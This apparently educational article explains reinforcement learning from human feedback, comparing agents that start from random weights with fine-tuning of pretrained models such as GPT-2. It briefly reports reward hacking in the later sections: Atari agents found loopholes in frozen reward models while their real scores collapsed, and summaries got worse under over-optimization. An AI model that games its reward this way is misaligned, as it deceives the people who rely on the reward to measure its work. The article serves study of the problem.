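# Learning from human feedback: starting from random behaviour versus fine-tuning a pretrained model

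## Two starting points for learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People look at samples of what the system does and pick the better ones. A second network learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the system more likely to do what this network scores highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the procedure up to deep neural networks, using video games and simulated robots. Their agents began with random weights, so at first they acted more or less at random. In 2019 a team at OpenAI applied the procedure instead to a language model that could already write fluent English. ChatGPT later made this use famous, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

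### Policies, episodes and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and has to learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most total reward. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) defines the field in much the same way and provides 31 tasks in which the actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint.

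Walker, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator, is a much-used task of this kind. At every time step the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers, which describe the body's position and motion, and returns an action of 6 numbers, the torques at the joints. The policy is the rule that leads from the one to the other. Strictly, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation; in modern work it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task, from the opening pose until the robot falls or the time runs out. *Quantification before Selection* (2022) lists the standard reward for Walker:

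reward at each step = forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques) + 1

The first term rewards progress, and the second subtracts a small penalty for effort. The constant 1 rewards the robot for staying up, because the robot keeps receiving it until a fall ends the episode.

Training then repeats in a loop. The agent runs some episodes with its current policy, the formula scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. Nobody shows the robot how to walk, so the algorithm can only strengthen behaviour that occurs during an episode. If no episode contains anything like a step, stepping cannot be rewarded. The agent therefore has to try actions whose value it cannot yet estimate, which is called exploration.

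The same terms apply to a language model that continues a sentence, and *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains what each one means in this setting. The situation is the text so far, such as "The robot walked across the". An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and an episode is one complete continuation. The environment only appends the chosen token and returns the longer text.

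GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in the 2019 experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Chaudhari and colleagues say that the size of this search space makes reinforcement learning difficult, and argue that a model needs pretraining on large amounts of text before it can represent the situations it will meet.

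### Why people supply the reward

Walking to the right is an easy goal to write as a formula, but many other goals are not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the modern procedure, gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task tends to produce behaviour that scores well without doing what was intended. The problem is milder for a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours on a backflip formula, and that the resulting robot flipped less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human judgments. The problem is worse for language. Chaudhari and colleagues mention humour, for which nobody has a formula.

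People can often recognise the behaviour they want even when they cannot specify it or do it themselves. Zhang and colleagues compare the human judge to a sports coach who could not match the athlete's performance but whose comments still improve it.

Agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many for a person to give every reward directly. Even the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice, but less than an hour of a person's time. The solution is a reward model, a network that learns from a modest number of human judgments to score any piece of behaviour, and then gives the rewards in the person's place for the rest of training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also gives saving human input as the reason for using reward models with language models.

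Human judges usually compare two or more pieces of behaviour and say which is best, rather than scoring each one. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare more consistently than they score, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had the same problem with absolute scores in their language experiments (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

A comparison is not a score, however, so something has to connect the two. Both teams used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for behaviours A and B, then

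P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The reward model's penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the person chooses B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average penalty over all the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

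People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the options are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% above to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and both teams had to set one by convention. A high score means only that people would probably prefer the behaviour to the alternatives they have seen, not that the behaviour is good. For example, if every robot in the sample falls over, the one that falls most slowly gets the top score.

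### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining makes a language model fluent. The network processes a very large body of text and predicts the next token at each position. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes this as self-supervision, because the text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything.

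Pretraining produces a base model, which can do a great deal before anyone has ranked its outputs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with 32 billion weights, pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. As a base model, it scored 80.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, 65.8% on the short programming tasks of HumanEval, and 43.8% on the harder competition problems of MATH. These scores somewhat overstate what a model learns from raw web text alone, because the developers followed pretraining with a smaller stage of 100 billion tokens, into which they deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning.

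A base model does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows a large one, Llama 3.1 405B, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush immediately, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and what sort of calendar year 2009 was. A version with further training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both produce the right answer, but the base model keeps going because it is continuing the text as if it were a web page.

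Later training changes the probabilities of such continuations, and researchers need a measure of how much. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take samples from a distribution P, work out for each sample how many times more probable it is under P than under a second distribution Q, and average the logarithms of those ratios:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

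KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if P can produce something to which Q gives zero probability. Suppose that after "The robot walked across the" a base model gives "room" and "street" 50% each, and that training moves this to 90% and 10%. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37 nats. The divergence of the old policy from the new is about 0.51 nats, so the order matters. The divergence over a whole continuation is the sum of the contributions from each token. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues let a policy move 8 nats from its starting point over 24 tokens, about a third of a nat per token.

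KL divergence describes both stages of a language model's training. Chaudhari and colleagues show that pretraining amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the model's distribution and that of its training text. During fine-tuning, the pretrained model serves as the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from this policy and subtracted a multiple of it, called the KL penalty, from the reward. The same penalty would not help Walker, because the robot starts with random weights and has no useful behaviour to preserve.

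### The first hundred episodes

The human judges in Christiano and colleagues' robotics experiments saw very different material from those in Ziegler and colleagues' text-continuation experiments.

| | Walker, random start | GPT-2, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | Random weights | Weights from pretraining on web text, then further training on books |
| One episode | One run of the robot | 24 tokens that continue an excerpt from a book |
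| One comparison | Two clips of about 1.5 seconds | Four continuations of the same excerpt |
| What the judge looks for | Movement to the right, then height | Positive sentiment, or vivid description |
| Initial reward model | Random weights | The language model's own weights, with a random final layer |

In the first hundred episodes, a random network sends Walker torques that have nothing to do with balance, so the figure jerks, buckles and falls. The judge is told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moves further to the right and to settle near-ties by height, and can also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The judge can usefully report that one fall went in a better direction than another, but because none of the clips shows walking, these comparisons give the reward model no information about what a good stride looks like. The judge can provide that only once the policy has improved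 enough to produce something like a stride.

The hundred continuations from GPT-2 are mostly passable English. Some are gloomy, some cheerful, some flat. GPT-2 learned grammar in pretraining, so the judge does not have to reward the first signs of it, and the continuations probably already include the cheerful sentence that the researchers want. But the options are now close, which makes it hard to choose between them. When Ziegler and colleagues made four-way choices about sentiment and about summaries, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

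A pretrained model's initial competence depends on the task, though. The same Olmo 3 base model that solved four in five school arithmetic problems scored 2.0% on a set of programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode. A judge who watched a hundred attempts at those puzzles would see about as much success as Walker's judge does, although the failed attempts would be plausible code. A pretrained model's samples therefore already include good behaviour for many of the things people ask of language models, but not necessarily for all of them.

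The older procedure had several features suited to an agent that could not yet do anything. It rewarded varied behaviour, used some of its labels on random behaviour, and kept collecting judgments as the agent reached situations that no judge had seen before. Which of these were needed because the agent started from random behaviour, and what replaces them when the policy is competent from its first sample? Comparing Walker with GPT-2 cannot answer this, because they differ in more than their starting policies. GPT-2's reward model also started from a pretrained model, and its environment is only a growing string of text. Control agents with pretraining and language models without it provide better evidence.

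## Training an agent that begins by acting at random

The simplest way to train an agent by feedback is to watch it and press a key whenever it does something good or bad. TAMER and COACH work like this, but they treat the key press differently. Both need a trainer who watches throughout, so they suit tasks that an agent can learn in minutes. Christiano and colleagues' procedure needs a person to judge only a tiny share of the agent's experience.

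### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer has one key for approval and another for disapproval, and can press either several times for emphasis. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how strongly the trainer will approve of action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction.

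The program adds up the key presses since the last time step and calls the total h. If h is not zero, it calculates

error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

and adjusts the function's weights to make the error smaller. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay as they are, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward over the whole future, whereas TAMER considers only the trainer's immediate reaction. If a Tetris player covers a gap and loses the game twenty pieces later, an algorithm that learns from the score has to determine which piece caused the loss. A trainer who sees the gap being covered can press the disapproval key at once. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already taken the long-term effects into account, so the agent only has to predict the trainer's reaction, which is a supervised learning problem.

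The agent's weights start at zero, and it never deliberately takes a random action. It explores in response to disapproval. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the approval the agent predicts for it eventually falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. Disapproval doesn't reliably lead the agent to good actions that the trainer doesn't know about. If the desired move hasn't appeared, Knox and Stone instruct trainers to punish more and praise less until it does, then praise it heavily.

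Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris agents in sessions of about 15 minutes. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines, while the best of the four score-based methods had reached about 5. Three of those methods later overtook TAMER, and one cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

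In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues extended the method to agents that see a game's raw screen images. They tested it on Atari Bowling, and Zhang and colleagues report that the agents eventually played better than their trainers. The policy still had to learn which actions to take, but the agent didn't have to learn to process images from scratch, because Warnell's team had pretrained a network to compress them.

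### COACH: comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour

TAMER models approval as depending only on the action and the situation. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using a virtual dog whose moves they had scripted in advance.

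Online participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. In the first two episodes the dog walked through the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third episode every dog took the detour. Participants rated the first step of this detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if their dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

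COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy from s onward. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always picks the worst action, V is about 0, so the middle action has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always picks the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. The best action's advantage has by then shrunk to about zero, so the trainer can stop praising it.

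In COACH, positive feedback makes the agent's recent actions more probable and negative feedback makes them less probable, without a reward model. One of COACH's developers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera features that the developers had designed by hand.

TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours, and it forgot earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still near the ball. Later, a single press of praise for staying still made the robot drive off, because TAMER treated the smaller number of presses as a correction. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. However, the trainer knew COACH well, and the team presented the robot study as qualitative.

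MacGlashan and colleagues also showed that the basic COACH update reaches a local optimum if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can still behave suboptimally with this and two other kinds of feedback. They proposed an episodic variant and proved that it converges with all three.

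Christiano and colleagues object that methods like COACH learn only during episodes in which a trainer gives feedback, and that TAMER had been used only on much simpler tasks. Their own Atari agents trained for 50 million time steps, or more than 900 hours of play at normal speed, which would take a trainer about 23 working weeks to watch.

### Three processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues split the work into three processes:

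1. The agent acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The program selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far and passes its updated weights back to the first process.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps practising while the judge looks at clips. Each clip lasts 1 to 2 seconds, and the contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a query. The 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game contain about five hours of footage, roughly half a percent of what the agent plays. Zhang and colleagues still count this among the methods that need a person available during learning, although the person no longer has to watch everything the agent does.

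The agent needs a reward at every time step, but the judge compares whole clips. The reward model therefore predicts a reward for each step, and the program adds these up over each clip to get r(A) and r(B) in the Bradley–Terry formula. No single comparison shows which moment in the preferred clip was good, so the reward model has to learn this from many comparisons.

At first, the judge compares clips of an untrained network. Christiano and colleagues collected 500 such comparisons for each Atari game and a quarter of the total for each robot (175 of 700). For Atari, they also trained the reward model on these comparisons for 200 passes before the policy began to learn, because they feared the policy might otherwise irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

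The program trains three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and the agent receives the average of their normalized predictions. To choose which pairs to show the judge, the program draws ten times as many as it needs and keeps those on which the three models disagree most. For example, a pair for which the models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred has priority over one for which all three give it 70%.

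The researchers also removed clues that the agent could have used to learn about its task without human help. In Walker, an episode normally ends when the robot falls, from which the agent could learn that falling matters, so they replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

### How close this came to training on the true reward

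The robot tasks and the Atari games each have a reward function. The researchers hid it from the agent and compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. They also ran versions with synthetic labels, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so they could separate human mistakes from weaknesses of the method.

On the eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although the results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually leads to high reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. But on Ant, a four-legged robot,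 human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because the judges had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

The Atari results were more mixed. Each game received 5,500 human labels.

| Game | Result compared with training on the game's score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic labels matched it or came close, even with only 3,300 |
| Seaquest | Synthetic labels eventually came close, but more slowly |
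| Q*bert | Synthetic labels eventually came close; with human labels, the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic labels produced large improvements but never matched it |
| Enduro | Human labels beat it |

Enduro is a racing game in which the player scores by passing other cars. An agent that steers at random rarely passes one, so it learns little from the score. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing, which let the agent improve before it could pass a car. Human judgment can therefore help an agent discover a behaviour, provided some of its clips are already slightly closer to that behaviour than others.

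Across both sets of tasks, human judging took 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment. However, each result based on human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robots.

### What happened when they removed parts

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered, using synthetic labels throughout. Collecting all the labels at the beginning of training was particularly damaging. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

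Their explanation is that the situations the agent visits change during training, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. They do not explain why the missing part in Pong was scoring, but it is probably because a random paddle misses the ball constantly and rarely gets it past the opponent. The early clips would then contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one.

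Choosing queries by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and say they would ideally choose queries by how much information they expect the answer to provide. A pair of clips can cause disagreement simply because it is strange, and the judge's answer may then be of little use for other clips.

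They also tried training the reward model on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. For the robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied a lot in size, which made the exact numbers hard to predict. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

Shortening the clips to a single frame made each comparison much less useful. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Judges needed some time to understand what was happening, so very short clips saved them little effort. The team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

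### Demonstrations before preferences

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, identified two problems with starting from random behaviour. Random exploration reaches too few kinds of situation, so the judge sees clips too similar to give much feedback on. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of the judge's time.

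They therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert playing the game. The judge's first 500 comparisons then used clips from the imitating agent, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used clips from one acting at random. Training then continued much as before, with new comparisons as the agent improved.

Agents without demonstrations made no progress in Private Eye or in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the player must complete long sequences of moves before scoring. Most of these experiments used synthetic labels, which treat two clips without points as a tie, so comparisons give the reward model very little to learn from until the agent scores.

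Five recorded games, about 20 minutes of play, changed this for Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers also added automatic labels ranking the expert's clips above the agent's, the agent reached about 3,000 points, still far below the expert's average of 33,220. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

In Enduro, however, adding demonstrations made the agents worse, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute to the expert's relatively poor play. The expert averaged only 641 points, while agents trained without demonstrations reached about 1,600.

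In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstrations gave the agent a better starting policy and also influenced the rest of training. The algorithm kept them in memory permanently and continued to penalize the agent for ranking other actions above the expert's. When the researchers gradually removed this penalty, performance rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these two games, the agent therefore needed both a good start and something to keep it near the expert's behaviour.

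Real human judges did not solve the exploration problem either. Ibarz and colleagues had expected them to help by rewarding promising exploration, as human judges had in Christiano and colleagues' work on Enduro. The annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, but the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

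### Which difficulty each design choice addresses

Agents that start from random behaviour are hard to train because their behaviour changes completely during training, the reward changes as the reward model learns, and they have to discover good behaviour before anyone can reward it. The main design choices address these difficulties to different degrees.

**Online labels.** Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training because the agent kept reaching new situations. Results from Ibarz and colleagues suggest that new labels can still be needed when the reward model has already seen skilled play. They froze reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than those trained with continuing labels. These agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the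 actual score collapsed.

Online training also helps protect against an agent that exploits the reward model's mistakes, because judges can mark the exploitative behaviour as bad once it becomes common. Starting with a competent policy would reduce the need to teach the reward model about entirely new kinds of behaviour, but the agent could still exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The Atari agents received labels at a decreasing rate, roughly proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), where T is the number of time steps so far. The rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. Christiano and colleagues chose this schedule to balance the need for a good reward model from the start against the need to update it as the agent changes. They also trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old behaviour would not outweigh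 new behaviour. The schedule makes most sense if behaviour changes fastest at the beginning, which is likely for an agent that starts with a random policy, although they do not give this as a reason.

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy directly, using the rewards from its recent episodes. Christiano and colleagues preferred these algorithms because the reward model keeps changing, and other researchers had already used them successfully on similar problems. One plausible advantage is that the rewards from recent episodes are up to date, whereas an algorithm that stores long-term value estimates has to correct them whenever the reward model changes.

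This turned out not to be essential. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, an algorithm that learns such value estimates from stored experience, and recalculated the rewards with the current reward model each time they reused it. Without demonstrations, their agents scored about 1,600 in Enduro, compared with 0 for the policy-gradient agents, but only 3,000 in BeamRider, compared with 10,000. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different numbers of labels, but both kinds of algorithm could learn from a changing reward.

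**The entropy bonus.** Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

A policy that chooses each of four actions 25% of the time has an entropy of about 1.39 nats. If it chooses one action 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. An entropy bonus adds a small multiple of the entropy to the reward. This is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses every action equally often.

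For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. They kept its usual settings except for the entropy bonus, which encourages varied actions and which they set to 0.01 on every task but one. They explain that the limit on updates could leave the agent exploring too little if the reward changed. An agent that had settled on one way of moving would have few alternatives to try when the reward model began to score another more highly. Their stated reason for the adjustment was this changing reward, but varied actions also help an agent discover things in the first place.

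An agent exploring at random can only discover behaviour that is reasonably likely to happen by chance. A Pong paddle that moves at random will sometimes hit the ball. The DQN agents took random actions 10% of the time at first and 1% later, but in Montezuma's Revenge this never produced enough of the right moves in a row for them to learn anything from preferences alone.

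## Applying the same recipe to a pretrained language model

When Ziegler and colleagues applied the 2017 procedure to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, they kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning but changed or removed most of the rest.

### The 2019 procedure

Training for a style, such as cheerful writing, went as follows:

1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of each book excerpt, and a paid labeler picked the best.
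2. The reward model trained on these choices.
3. The policy, which began as a copy of GPT-2, wrote 2 million continuations, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise their scores.
4. In some runs, labelers also judged continuations from the current policy, and the program retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

Offering four options saves labour because the labeler reads the excerpt only once. To extend the Bradley–Terry formula to four options, the program divides the exponential of one score by the sum of all four exponentials. If the reward model scores the continuations 2, 1, 1 and 0, the predicted probability that the labeler will choose the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 2.72 + 1), or about 53%.

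The policy's reward for continuing excerpt x with text y was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training and ρ is the original GPT-2, which serves as the reference policy. If π is 20 times as likely as ρ to write a certain continuation, and β is 0.1, the program subtracts 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. Averaged over the policy's own continuations, the log ratio is the KL divergence of π from ρ. Without this penalty, the policy's text degenerated into repeated words.

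Two runs with the same β could end at different distances from GPT-2, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance instead of a fixed β, using 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. The program raised β when the policy was too far from GPT-2 and lowered it when the policy was too close, by at most 2% at a time.

The reinforcement learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method like those used in 2017. It makes several updates from each batch of episodes while discouraging large changes to the policy.

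| Part of the method | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A model of human comparisons | A model of human comparisons | Kept |
| Type of optimiser | Policy gradient | Policy gradient (PPO) | Kept |
| Starting weights of policy and reward model | Random | GPT-2's, with a random final layer for the reward model | Changed |
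| What the judge compares | Two short clips from longer episodes | Four complete texts | Changed |
| What the reward model scores | Every time step | The complete text | Changed |
| Term added to the reward | Entropy bonus | KL penalty | Replaced |
| When people label | Throughout training | Before training or throughout | Made optional |
| Number of reward models | Three, averaged | One | Dropped |
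| Choice of queries | Pairs on which the models disagree | Samples from the policy | Dropped |
| Allowance for random errors | 10% of answers | None | Dropped |

A 24-token continuation, unlike an Atari game, is short enough for the judge to see in full, so it needs only one score. The KL penalty replaced the entropy bonus, since it also discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few outputs. The penalty favours variety among texts that are likely under GPT-2, whereas an entropy bonus favours variety of any kind, including gibberish.

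Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, hoping each task would help the network learn the other. This didn't work because the policy learned from 2 million episodes and the reward model from at most 60,000 labels. Keeping the shared network good at both tasks would have required many passes through the labels, causing overfitting.

### Style from 5,000 comparisons

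The researchers first tested the method with simulated choices instead of human ones. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to recognise positive sentiment, then treated whichever continuation it rated highest as the preferred one. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a small GPT-2 did nearly as well as when they trained it directly on the classifier's score.

Human labelers then judged the real tasks. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the policy beat the untuned GPT-2 on 88% of excerpts for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description, based on 1,024 excerpts and a majority vote of three labelers on each. On the sentiment task, labelers also preferred this policy 77% of the time to one trained on the review classifier.

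Tuning visibly changes the model's style. One excerpt ends with three people walking up to a police counter, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The untuned model continues with routine questions and introductions. In all three of the tuned model's published continuations, the constable smiles at the visitors.

More labels added little. Labelers chose the 5,000-label policy over a 20,000-label one 48% of the time for sentiment and 47% for description. Collecting the labels during training didn't help either. Policies with 5,000 offline labels won 50% and 48% of comparisons against policies with 5,000 online labels. In 2017, by contrast, collecting all the labels at the start had produced Pong agents that never tried to score. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data, because pretrained models can learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples.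 The starting policy probably helped too, since offline labels on GPT-2's samples already covered fluent text of the right kind.

A programming error showed how much a pretrained policy can already do. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write what labelers liked least while staying close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, and the policy soon produced nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

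### Summaries that copied

Summarization was harder. The policy had to summarize either Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, in up to 75 tokens. The main models learned from 60,000 online labels. Labelers then compared their summaries with several alternatives:

| Alternative | Main model preferred, Reddit | Main model preferred, news |
|---|---|---|
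| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Same method with 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |

One model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of a post, so it had not mastered summarization. The main models copied 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries, and 98% in their news summaries, whole from the source. They did choose what to copy, and usually skipped greetings and other preamble.

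A model can easily write accurate summaries by copying. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries from the main models were accurate, compared with only 6 of each from the untuned GPT-2. The labelers' instructions penalized false statements and did not mention copying. The untuned model already copied sometimes, and was accurate when it did, so training strengthened this behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check a summary.

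The researchers also tried a stronger starting policy, a GPT-2 that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries. After the same reinforcement learning, it copied only 6% of sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, which was closer to the behaviour they wanted. But it paraphrased badly, sometimes swapping names, and only 11 of 30 summaries were accurate on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news. Labelers preferred the copying model 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news.

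Online labels seem to have mattered more here than for style, but the evidence is weak. The online model's win rate over the offline one on Reddit is 64% in the results table but 71% in the introduction, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Each model came from a single training run, and runs varied considerably. On 60% of posts, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of online labels on an automatic measure of summary quality could be largely noise.

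Ziegler and colleagues described several problems with online labelling. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and labellers had to answer quickly, which made it hard to spot careless work before it reached the reward model. An early version of the procedure had also asked for scores from 1 to 10, but these drifted as labellers got used to the improving samples. MacGlashan and colleagues had found the same effect with their virtual dog. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting a large batch of labels, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collecting another batch from the new policy.

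### Better starting policies

The next OpenAI project adopted this compromise and made imitation of human examples a standard first step. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights and trained them on Reddit posts paired with their writers' own summaries. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the tokens of a human-written response, just as it learned to predict web text in pretraining. They used the resulting model as the starting policy, the reference policy and the starting point for the reward model.

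Ibarz and colleagues also started with demonstrations, but they needed the demonstrations for games in which their agents otherwise made no progress. A pretrained model can already produce some kind of summary, and supervised fine-tuning makes good summaries more common.

Stiennon and colleagues also trained their labelers more closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries from the current policy, earlier models and human writers.

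People preferred the 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of this preference was due to the tuned models' longer summaries, but the 6.7-billion-weight model still won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length. The study does not show whether collecting human comparisons is a better use of resources than collecting more human-written examples, because the team could not afford to collect an equivalent number of high-quality examples.

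Optimizing too strongly for the reward model's score made the summaries worse. The team reduced the KL penalty in steps and asked labelers to judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually higher predicted preference corresponded to lower actual preference. Starting from a pretrained model therefore did not remove the problem that Ibarz and colleagues had found in Atari, where agents exploited a frozen reward model.

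InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to instructions of almost any kind. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used three sets of prompts to train GPT-3:

- about 13,000 prompts with responses for supervised fine-tuning, which labelers wrote themselves
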